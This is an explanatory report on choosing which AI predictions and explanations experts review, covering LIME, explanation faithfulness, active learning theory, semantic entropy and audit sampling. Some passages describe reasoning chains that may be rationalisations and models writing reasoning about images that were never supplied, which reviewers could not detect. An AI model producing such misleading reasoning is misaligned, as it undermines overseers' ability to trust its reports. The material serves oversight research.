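# Choosing which AI predictions and explanations experts should review

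## What a limited review budget can buy

Hospitals, banks, newsrooms and laboratories use AI systems to read scans, screen loan applications, check factual claims and solve technical problems. These systems produce answers much faster than experts can check them, so anyone who wants expert oversight has to decide which answers the experts will see. The review budget is the number of items, or the hours of expert time, available for checking. Even a small research project can have more answers to check than its budget allows. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed physicists to check 237 AI-written solutions to hard physics problems, but had the resources to check only 174.

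Which items experts should review depends on the purpose of the review. A prediction can be worth an hour of an expert's time for one purpose but not for another.

### What the reviewer sees

In the simplest arrangement, a reviewer sees an input, such as an X-ray or an email, and the model's prediction, then judges whether the prediction is right. Many systems also show an explanation, which is whatever the system presents as the basis for its prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. The display lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge.

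That display highlights features of the input. Ribeiro and his co-authors built it with a method they called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to the model's inner workings. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, divides the method into four steps. LIME first splits the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words or image patches. It then makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of pieces removed or greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. Next it fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Finally it displays the pieces with the largest coefficients.

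In symbols, let f be the model, x the original input, z an altered copy, and z′ a list of ones and zeros recording which pieces the copy keeps. LIME looks for coefficients w that make this sum small:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D measures the distance between the copy and the original, σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance, and a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the result short enough to read. A large positive coefficient on "sneeze" means only that, among copies close to this patient's record, the model's flu score tended to be higher when the word was present. According to Knab and colleagues, the known weaknesses are that repeating the method can highlight different pieces, the simple formula may match the model badly, and running the model many times is slow.

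Highlights also don't show which property of a feature mattered. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a highlighted red sports car, where the prediction could depend on the object being a car, a sports car, or red. Explanations in named concepts are meant to remove this ambiguity. One part of the model scores the raw input on concepts that people understand, such as whether a loan applicant is a professional, and a second part combines the scores into a decision, usually as a weighted sum. A reviewer can then dispute either a concept's score or its weight. However, somebody has to choose the concepts, and a model can learn them badly.

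In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes a language model's free-text explanations from its reasoning chain (or chain of thought), the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. Some systems write the free-text explanation after predicting, so it cannot have influenced the prediction. A reasoning chain can influence the answer, but Sun warns that it may still be a rationalisation.

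### Right answers, wrong reasons

A prediction can be right or wrong, and the reason given for it can be sound or unsound, which makes four combinations. Yeadon and colleagues counted how many of the physics solutions in their study fell into each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the solutions as numbered steps.

| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
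| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

The zero is partly due to the scoring rule, which counts any step that asserts a wrong result as a false step. Wrong predictions with a reasonable basis occur elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an image network a picture of an acoustic guitar. The network labelled it an electric guitar, and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have. Reviewers need to recognise such cases because the remedy is different. Making the network ignore fretboards would remove a feature that does identify guitars.

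Right answers with unsound reasons are harder to find. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, gives an example. Some pupils solve (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and "it's negative", which gives the correct answer, −3. The same rule fails on (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3, but a teacher who marks only the first problem can't tell that the reasoning is unsound.

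A label check, which compares the prediction with the correct answer, also misses flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that, on their 237 solutions, a label check alone would have a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions it flags and the share of clean ones it passes) of 0.888, but would catch none of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers. They also had eight language models judge the solutions with and without the correct answer. When the models had the answer, the share they caught of flawed solutions with wrong answers rose by about 30 percentage points. For the 24 with right answers, the share fell by 8 points, too small a change to distinguish from chance in so few cases.

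In trained classifiers, the unsound reason is often a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data without determining it. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists several in medical image questions, including unusually specific answer options and marks on the image that point to the target. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them from the atheism group. Its accuracy on websites about the two subjects was only 57.3%. After the researchers removed many such words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the websites. Anyone choosing between the two versions by checking labels on the original data would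 have picked the one that did worse on the websites.

Two later cases suggest that the problem extends beyond small text classifiers. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a network to detect disease in sugar beet leaves, and it reached 99% balanced accuracy. Its explanations highlighted the agar in which the leaf samples sat. When the team replaced the background in the test images with an average colour from the training images, accuracy dropped to 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models questions about images without supplying the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy on six benchmarks, and their written reasoning described images that did not exist. Someone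 reading only that reasoning would have had little chance of noticing that the images were missing.

Explanations can help reviewers notice a model's shortcut if they show it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After the students saw the same predictions with highlights, three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The test had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without highlights, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

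Estimates of how often correct answers have unsound reasoning vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers. In one example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying by 0.2 and gets 12, because two mistakes cancel. But the models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and already old, other language models judged the reasoning, and the threshold was strict, since one half-right step in a chain of two was enough to count as flawed. In the physics solutions, 24 of 154 correct answers (16%) had errors in their reasoning. Eight of these errors were in exploratory work or were repaired later, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were slips that could not have changed the answer. Only two undermined the argument for the answer, so an expert checking for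 false statements would find 24, but only two of them would reveal an answer that was right by luck.

### Whether the explanation is the real one

A reviewer's use of an explanation depends on its faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would signal an error, but the highlights would not reflect how the model works. Experts also cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood how the model reached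 its answer would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is best treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simple enough to read leaves something out.

Researchers test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly. They delete the words it highlights and see whether the model's confidence falls, or keep only those words and see whether the prediction stays the same. With reasoning chains, they may change a step and see whether the answer changes, or add a hint to the question and check whether the chain mentions it. Sun trained models to score better on one measure of reasoning-chain faithfulness and found that this did not consistently improve their scores on other measures. A good score on a single test is therefore fairly weak evidence of faithfulness.

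Correcting an inaccurate explanation can waste part of a review budget. In the husky example, suppose the highlights fall on the snow and a reviewer marks the snow as irrelevant. If the classifier did use the snow, retraining on that correction can break the dependence. If the highlight was an accident of LIME's random copies, the correction targets a dependence that never existed and leaves the classifier's real faults in place. Teso and colleagues call such corrections uninformative for the machine and ultimately wasteful. It is arguably worse when the classifier uses the snow but the highlights fall on the animal's ears, and the reviewer approves the prediction.

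### Three reasons to review

One reason to review a prediction is to catch an error before it does harm, as when a radiologist reads a scan before the patient hears the result. The review prevents harm only if the prediction is wrong and the expert notices. The budget should go to predictions that are likely to be wrong, or whose errors would do the most harm.

An expert's corrections can also be used to train the model. Most of the benefit then comes from improving predictions the expert never sees, so an item's value depends on how much its correction changes the model. Reviewing a correct prediction that relies on a shortcut may improve the model more than reviewing an error caused by a blurred photograph.

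Managers and regulators often want to estimate how often the system is wrong. For that purpose, a correct prediction is as informative as an error. To generalize from the reviewed items to the rest, they need to know each item's inclusion probability, which is the chance, fixed in advance, that it will be drawn for review. The simplest way to fix this probability is to draw items at random.

Much of the research on selecting items grew out of the teaching aim, under the name active learning. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe its standard "pool-based" form, which runs as a loop:

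1. Train a model on a small set of items with known answers.
2. Score every item in a large unlabelled pool by how much its answer would be likely to improve the model.
3. Pick the item, or batch of items, with the highest score.
4. Ask an expert for the correct answer.
5. Add the answer to the training set, retrain, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

The model's own uncertainty is a common substitute for the score in step 2, and selecting items this way is called uncertainty sampling. In the classic loop, the expert sees only the input. Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, also shows the prediction and an explanation, and lets the expert correct both. They note that the loop tends to pick items on which the model is uncertain and likely to be wrong. Those items are useful for teaching the model, but an expert who sees only them gets a distorted picture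 of the model as a whole.

### Ten thousand predictions, two hundred reviews

In a made-up example of this conflict, a model has made 10,000 predictions and the experts can review 200. The model made 9,000 of the predictions with high confidence, and 1% of these are wrong. It made the other 1,000 with low confidence, and 30% of these are wrong. Another 900 of the high-confidence predictions are correct but rely on a shortcut. The table shows what the experts would find on average if they drew their 200 items at random from all the predictions or from only the low-confidence ones.

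| Group | In the full set | In 200 random reviews | In 200 reviews of unsure items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, correct, no shortcut | 8,010 | 160.2 | 0 |
| Confident, correct, shortcut | 900 | 18 | 0 |
| Confident, wrong | 90 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Unsure, correct | 700 | 14 | 140 |
| Unsure, wrong | 300 | 6 | 60 |

Reviewing the unsure items catches far more errors than reviewing a random draw, about 60 compared with about 8. But even with five times the budget, enough to review every unsure prediction, experts would find only 300 of the 390 errors. The other 90 are confident errors, wrong predictions to which the model gives high probability, and they are scattered among 9,000 items that this strategy never selects for review.

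Reviewing the unsure items finds more errors, but a random draw is better for estimating the error rate. The true rate is 390 in 10,000, or 3.9%, and the random draw gives that figure on average. Someone who took the 200 unsure items as typical of the whole set would report 30%.

The shortcut cases complicate the teaching aim. The random draw includes about 18 of them, and the unsure items include none, because the shortcut helps make the model confident. An expert who checks only the labels will mark all 18 as correct. One who reads the explanations will notice the shortcut only where the explanations are faithful enough to show it. The 900 predictions that rely on the shortcut cause no errors while it works. If it stopped working and accuracy on them fell to 50%, as happened with the leaf classifier, they would produce 450 new errors, more than the whole set contains now.

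The experts could also split the budget, reviewing 100 items drawn at random from the full set and 100 of the unsure items. They would catch about 34 errors, see about 9 shortcut cases, and still have a random sample for estimating the error rate, though it would be half the size.

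## Mathematical results on reviewing what the model is unsure of

In the example of the 10,000 predictions, the model was either confident or unsure about each item. Real classifiers give a probability to each possible answer, and a review system has to use those probabilities to rank items. Three formulas are commonly used for this. In them, P(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and y₁ and y₂ are its most probable and second most probable answers.

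- Least confidence is 1 − P(y₁). The item with the highest value goes to the expert first.
- Margin is P(y₁) − P(y₂). The item with the lowest value goes first, because a small gap means that two answers are nearly tied.
- Entropy is −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), where the sum runs over all the answers and the unit is the bit. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when all the answers are equally probable. The item with the highest value goes first.

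When there are two possible answers, the formulas give the same ranking because each ranks items by how close their probabilities are to 0.5, closest first. With three or more answers, the rankings can differ, as in these made-up probabilities for three X-rays.

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Neither | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
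| X-ray B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| X-ray C | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.52 |

An expert with time for only one X-ray would review B under least confidence, A under margin and C under entropy. On A, the model gives one answer almost no probability and the other two nearly equal probabilities. On C, one answer is clearly the most probable, but the remaining probability is spread evenly, which raises the entropy.

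Least confidence scores each item by the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer is wrong. If these estimates are accurate, the sum of the scores for a set of items is the number of errors an expert should expect to find there, so reviewing the items with the highest scores catches the most errors on average. No argument this simple supports using least confidence to choose items for training the model, and comparisons of the three formulas have had mixed results.

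Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave uncertainty sampling its name. They trained classifiers to pick out news headlines on particular subjects, each covering 0.07% to 0.5% of about 319,000 headlines. The program started with three examples of a subject and then ran 249 rounds. In each round it took the two headlines whose estimated probability of being on the subject was just above 0.5 and the two just below, looked up their stored labels and retrained the classifier. Random selection needed up to 500 times as many labels for an equally good classifier. The rarity of the subjects probably explains much of this difference. If one headline in a thousand is on the subject, a random sample of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing none, and nearly all the labelling effort goes into irrelevant headlines.

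### Blurred scans and unfamiliar ones

A model can give a probability near 0.5 because a scan is too blurred for anyone to read, or because its training data contained few scans of that kind. An expert's answer would help the model little with blurred scans but might help it a lot with unfamiliar ones. The prediction's entropy is the same in both cases, so a program that selects items by entropy can keep returning to those whose labels are inherently noisy, as Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) point out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*.

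Comparing several models helps to separate the two cases. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training a committee of models on the same labelled data, then asking for the label of the item the models disagree on most. In the two simplified problems they analysed mathematically, the error fell exponentially with the number of labels, whereas with randomly chosen items it fell much more slowly, as an inverse power of that number.

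One measure of the committee's disagreement is vote entropy:

−Σ (V(y)/C) · log₂(V(y)/C)

Here C is the number of models and V(y) is the number whose top answer is y. With four models, a two-two split scores 1 bit, a three-one split scores 0.81 bits, and a unanimous vote scores 0. Vote entropy doesn't measure how confident each model is. If two models give "yes" a probability of 0.51 and the other two give it 0.49, the score is still 1 bit, although the four predictions are almost identical.

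Houlsby and colleagues used the probabilities themselves. Their aim was to choose the item whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Calculating this directly means updating the model for every candidate item and every possible answer. However, the information that the answer gives about the parameters equals the information that the parameters give about the answer. The calculation therefore needs only the current predictions:

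BALD(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

H is entropy, and BALD stands for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. The score is high when the committee as a whole is uncertain but each member is confident. The next table applies the formula to a yes-or-no question.

| Probabilities of "yes" | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
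| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half 1, half 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first three rows the average prediction is 0.5, so uncertainty sampling would treat them alike. When every member gives 0.5, the score is 0 bits, because the expert's answer would fit all the members equally well and so would not help choose between them. When half the members are sure of "yes" and half are sure of "no", the score is exactly 1 bit, because the answer rules out half the committee.

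A BALD score of 0 means that the committee has nothing to learn from the item, but a review can still be useful. When every member gives 0.5, the score is 0 even though the prediction is wrong half the time, and a hospital that wants to catch errors before they reach patients should have someone check it. BALD is meant for choosing items to train the committee on, so least confidence is the better choice for catching these errors.

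### How many labels disagreement can save

Mathematicians have worked out how many expert labels a program can save by requesting them only for cases on which candidate rules disagree. In the standard example, a disease is present exactly when a blood marker exceeds some cut-off, and a program has to find that cut-off from patients whom an expert has diagnosed. Dasgupta explains in *Two faces of active learning* that reaching an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε randomly chosen diagnoses, or on the order of 100 for an error rate of 1%.

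A program can greatly reduce the number of diagnoses needed by choosing the patients. It sorts 100 undiagnosed patients by marker level, and the expert diagnoses the one in the middle. If that patient is ill, so is everyone with a higher level, and the cut-off must lie in the lower half. Each diagnosis halves the range in which the cut-off can lie, so seven are enough. The advantage over random choice grows as the target error rate falls. For an error rate of one in a million, about 20 diagnoses are enough if the program chooses the patients, compared with a million if they are chosen at random.

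The general theory replaces the cut-off with any set of candidate rules, called hypotheses. The rules that fit every label so far form the version space. The disagreement region contains the cases to which at least two of these rules assign different labels. In the blood marker example, this region is the gap between the highest level known to be healthy and the lowest known to be ill.

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner devised a method, now called CAL, that takes cases one at a time in random order. If a case lies in the disagreement region, the expert labels it and CAL discards every rule that gets it wrong. Otherwise, CAL uses the label that all the remaining rules give. CAL does not search for the most informative case, but the expert still avoids most of the labelling. With 100 patients in random order and a cut-off in the middle, the expert makes about nine diagnoses on average.

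CAL's efficiency depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, analyses this with a number called the disagreement coefficient, θ. Let h* be the correct rule, and let B(h*, r) be all the rules that differ from it on at most a share r of cases. DIS is the region where rules in a set disagree. Then θ is the largest value, over all r above 0, of this ratio:

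P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r

*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses a version of θ that considers only values of r above the target error ε. In the cut-off example, the rules within r = 5% of the correct one have cut-offs that are too high or too low by up to 5% of patients. At least two of these rules disagree with each other on 10% of patients, so the ratio of disagreement to r is 2, as it is for any smaller r. Hanneke also shows that for flat boundaries through the centre of data spread evenly over a sphere, θ grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, it is between about 8 and 31.

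A numerical example shows why CAL saves labels. Suppose the surviving cut-offs disagree on 40% of patients. After enough labels from that region, every surviving cut-off is wrong on at most 1/(2θ) of it. Here θ is 2, so that is a quarter of the region, or 10% of all patients. By the definition of θ, rules that close to the correct one can disagree on at most 2 × 10% = 20% of patients. The region has halved, and another batch of about the same number of labels will halve it again.

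This argument implies that roughly θ · d · log(1/ε) labels are needed, compared with d/ε for random selection. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the rules can assign every possible combination of labels. It measures how flexible the set of rules is, and equals 1 for cut-offs. The formula shows how the number of labels needed grows, but it is a poor guide to setting a review budget. For the cut-off problem, Hanneke's exact bound guarantees an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence only after nearly 2,000 labels, far more than CAL would normally request.

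Some problems do not allow this reduction in the number of expert reviews. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* considers rules that classify values within an interval as positive. Suppose that patients are ill only when the marker lies in a narrow band containing 1% of them. Each "healthy" diagnosis rules out only a small part of the range, so finding the first ill patient takes on the order of 100 diagnoses. The program can search efficiently for the two ends of the band only after that. The disagreement coefficient for this band is 100. A rare fault in an AI system presents much the same problem, because reviewers have to find one instance before they can determine how far the fault extends.

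According to *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026), only a relatively limited family of rule sets allows an exponential saving in labels when the program must choose from an existing pool of cases. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, proved a large saving for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about its features. Their proof assumes that no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and that the data have a regular, grid-like structure. Without these assumptions, the number of labels needed grows much faster.

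### What noise does to the saving

The results so far assume that the expert's labels are always right and that one of the candidate rules is exactly correct. Binary search depends heavily on both assumptions. If the expert wrongly calls the first patient healthy, the program discards the half of the range that contains the true cut-off and never returns to it.

Later methods discard a rule only when there is strong statistical evidence that another is better. Their results depend on ν, the error rate of the best candidate rule. It can be above zero because experts make mistakes, because some cases are ambiguous, or because none of the candidate rules is correct. To get within ε of that best error rate, according to Dasgupta's survey of the theory, random selection and the best-known disagreement method of the time need roughly these numbers of labels:

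- random selection: d/ε + dν/ε²
- disagreement-based selection: θ · (d · log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²)

Suppose d is 1, the best rule is wrong on 10% of cases, and the target is to get within one percentage point of that error rate. Ignoring constants, the terms with ε² come to 1,000 labels for random selection and 100θ for disagreement-based selection. If the target is a tenth of a point, they come to 100,000 and 10,000θ. The saving is a factor of 10/θ however strict the target is, whereas without noise it keeps growing as the target becomes stricter.

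For many years it was unclear whether choosing which examples to label always helped when there was noise, since a large θ could cancel the gain. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that it does. The leading term in the number of labels no longer contains θ, and it is smaller than for random selection by a factor proportional to ν. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) repeats an older result that there is no gain in the worst case. The two results are compatible because the older one is about how fast the number of labels grows as ε shrinks, while Hanneke's is about the multiplier on that growth. Once the noise term dominates, halving ε takes about four times as many labels with either kind of selection.

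Larger savings are possible under milder conditions. *Interactive Machine Learning* describes one line of work that assumes limited noise near the boundary between the classes, and another that lets the classifier abstain on difficult cases. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) takes the second approach. Abstention suits a review system because a person can handle the cases the classifier declines to answer.

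Label noise near the decision boundary matters because disagreement-based methods increasingly choose cases there, and experts often find those cases hard too. A team that sets its review budget using experts' accuracy on ordinary cases may therefore get less reliable labels than it expected.

Dasgupta ran a simulation with ten-dimensional data in which the best rule had a 5% error rate. The disagreement method requested fewer than 70 of 500 labels, and after 50 labels, its error was as low as random selection's after about 500. It did no better than random selection, however, until the error had fallen to about 8%. Dasgupta set the method's threshold using information about the best rule that a real system wouldn't have, so the result shows roughly what is possible under ideal conditions.

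### Asking a language model the same question again

Researchers can estimate how unsure a language model is by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary. The answers can differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. This method doesn't require a short list of answers with a probability for each, which a model that writes free text doesn't have.

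*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes the procedure, which follows earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues. The researchers generate five answers to each question. Another model groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups, with each group's share of the answers used as its probability.

Suppose that five runs of a model give the maximum dose of a drug as "500 mg", "half a gram", "0.5 g", "250 mg" and "1 g". The first three mean the same, so the answers split 3, 1, 1, and the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

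−(0.6 · log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 · log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 · log₂ 0.2) = 0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46 ≈ 1.37 bits

Software that compared only the wording would find five different answers and give the maximum score of 2.32 bits.

Five runs give a coarse measure. When five answers are sorted into groups, there are only seven possible combinations of group sizes, so a set of 10,000 questions would have at most seven different scores and many ties. Five runs can also miss uncertainty. If the model gives its most likely answer 80% of the time, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five runs will produce it and the score will be 0. More runs reduce both problems but take more computation.

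Estimating how much a committee of models disagrees requires running different models. Repeated runs of one model all use the same parameters, so the variation between them estimates the entropy of that model's predictions, which is the quantity BALD subtracts. This entropy can be high for a question with several acceptable answers even if the model is already accurate on the subject, and an expert's answer would then improve the model little.

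*The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Wrong answers scored higher on average than correct ones, as expected (0.115 against 0.060), but the difference was too small to be of much use. The area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, was 0.58, where guessing would give 0.5. Classifiers that use the model's internal activity reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92. These questions are an unusually hard test for semantic entropy, because a model that has learned a misconception from its training text will tend to repeat it every time.

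### Errors on which the copies agree

Every score in this section comes from a model's probabilities or from differences between answers. If a model is confident in a wrong answer, and its copies or repeated runs give the same answer, the score is close to zero. The item then goes to the bottom of the ranking, where experts with a limited budget will never see it.

The theory of CAL excludes this case by assuming that one of the surviving rules is correct, so any answer they all share must be correct too. Without that assumption, the surviving rules can all agree on a wrong answer. Accurate probabilities don't solve the problem either. In the earlier example, a probability of 99% would be accurate for the 9,000 confident predictions, but it wouldn't show which 90 were wrong.

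Dasgupta gives an example in which a program never corrects its mistake, however many labels it receives. The cases lie along a line in four groups, which contain 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The program must choose one cut-off and classify cases to the left of it as negative and cases to the right as positive. From left to right, the first group is negative, the second is positive, the third changes from negative to positive halfway along, and the fourth is positive.

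A small random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups, so the program first places the cut-off between them, in the small group with mixed labels. It then requests labels only for cases close to the cut-off, all of which are in that group. It never checks the positive group further left, which it confidently labels negative. The program settles on a cut-off with a 5% error rate, although another cut-off would have a 2.5% error rate.

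CAL's noise-tolerant successors avoid this problem because they keep considering every plausible cut-off, including those on either side of the neglected group. In practice, a committee of, say, five neural networks trained on the same data offers weaker protection, because it is only a small sample of the models that would fit those data, and all five may make the same mistake.

Tan, Sun and colleagues' *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied wrong answers that a language model repeated, with the same meaning, in all 15 further runs. On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between runs. The low figures are largely a result of selecting errors on which the runs agreed. Methods that don't compare answers, such as reading the model's internal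 activity, also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. In two families of models, the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly as the models got larger, while other errors became much rarer.

The repeated errors were often specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. Comparing different models may therefore expose errors that repeated runs of one model cannot, though these models are now old and newer ones may share more errors.

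Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models eight times on each question, with their reasoning mode on and off. Because the parameters stayed the same, the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. The models also made fewer errors, with the share of problems they got wrong more than half the time falling from 37% to 14% on average.

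A reviewer of such a model would have fewer errors to find, but disagreement between runs would be less useful for finding them. Althoubi also found that, in the smaller model, a higher probability for the final answer went with correct answers when reasoning was off but with errors when it was on. Sending the least probable answers to experts would therefore have worked with reasoning off but picked the wrong items with it on.

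Because these scores don't use the explanation, they also can't identify correct predictions that rely on a shortcut. Training a committee of models doesn't help if every member learns the same shortcut.

The theory has the same limitation because it measures the distance between two rules by how often their answers differ. In the sugar beet study, a rule based on the leaf and one based on the agar would give almost the same answers for photographs from the same laboratory. A committee could contain both rules and hardly ever disagree, and a guarantee of 1% error on such photographs could hold for either. The rules would give different answers only on photographs with a different background. If the pool contains no such photographs, labelling all of it would still not show which rule the model had learned.

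## Mathematical results on audit sampling

Experts who review the most uncertain items first reach a model's confident errors last, if at all. A random sample tends to contain these errors in proportion to how common they are, and experts can use probability theory to calculate a limit on how many more the unreviewed items are likely to contain. They can therefore draw reliable conclusions about 10,000 predictions after checking 200, if they choose those 200 at random.

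If experts review 200 randomly drawn predictions and find no errors, an auditor can rule out error rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. If a share p of all predictions is wrong, each drawn prediction is correct with probability 1 − p, and all 200 are correct with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This probability is 5% when p is 1.49%, and smaller for any higher p. For other error-free samples, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of reviews, so ruling out error rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free reviews.

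The size of the full set barely affects the limit, so 200 reviews that find no errors give nearly the same limit for ten million predictions as for 10,000. The 95% confidence level describes how the method performs over many audits. If the error rate were above 1.5%, fewer than 5% of such audits would find no errors.

One error among the 200 raises the limit to about 2.35%. The calculation also assumes that experts recognise every error they see. If they notice only 80% of errors, 200 clean reviews rule out only error rates above about 1.9%.

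If experts don't select items at random, their reviews establish very little about the items they didn't review. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for what can be proved from the reviewed answers alone. If experts hand-pick 200 of 10,000 predictions and find them all correct, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, because the other 9,800 could all be wrong or all be right.

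### Sampling confident and unsure predictions at different rates

Most audits find errors, and the standard error then measures how far the estimated error rate typically is from the true one. For a simple random sample of n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate. With 200 reviews and the 3.9% error rate in the example of the 10,000 predictions, the standard error is 1.37 percentage points.

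An auditor can reduce this by treating the 9,000 confident predictions and the 1,000 unsure ones as separate strata, groups that each have their own sampling rate. The auditor estimates the error rate in each stratum, multiplies it by the stratum's share of the full set, and adds the results. The standard error is then

√( Σ W² · S² / n )

where the sum runs over the strata, W is a stratum's share of all items, n is the number of reviews it receives, and S² is p(1 − p) for its own error rate p. S is largest when half the items are wrong and close to zero when nearly all are right.

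Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimizes the squared standard error for a given budget. It gives each stratum a number of reviews proportional to W · S/√c, where c is the cost of one review. At this allocation, spending slightly more would reduce the squared standard error by the same amount in every stratum, so moving reviews between strata can't reduce it further. With equal costs, W · S is 0.0895 for the confident stratum and 0.0458 for the unsure one, so they receive 132 and 68 reviews.

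| Method | Confident items reviewed | Unsure items reviewed | Standard error (points) | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 180 | about 20 | 1.37 | 8 |
| Proportional allocation | 180 | 20 | 1.22 | 8 |
| Neyman allocation | 132 | 68 | 0.96 | 22 |
| Unsure items only | 0 | 200 | no estimate | 60 |

A simple random sample would need about 410 reviews to match the precision of Neyman allocation. Neyman allocation also finds nearly three times as many errors as the simple random sample, though far fewer than an audit of only uncertain items.

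Differences in review time can change the allocation a lot. Suppose an unsure prediction takes four times as long to check as a confident one, and reviewers have time for 200 predictions if all are confident. Neyman allocation then assigns 99 reviews to the confident stratum and 25 to the unsure one, for a standard error of about 1.28 points. Keeping the 132 to 68 ratio within the same total time would give a standard error of 1.36 points.

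The formula requires the error rates that the audit is supposed to find. Auditors usually start from a guess, an earlier audit or a small pilot sample. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the auditor still weights each stratum by its true share.

Rare errors cause a further problem when the auditor calculates the standard error from the sample. In the example, there is a 27% chance that 132 reviews of confident predictions will find no errors. The formula would then give that stratum a standard error of zero, as if its error rate were known exactly. Under the zero-failure rule, however, error rates of up to 2.2% in that stratum are still plausible, which would add up to 2 percentage points to the overall error rate.

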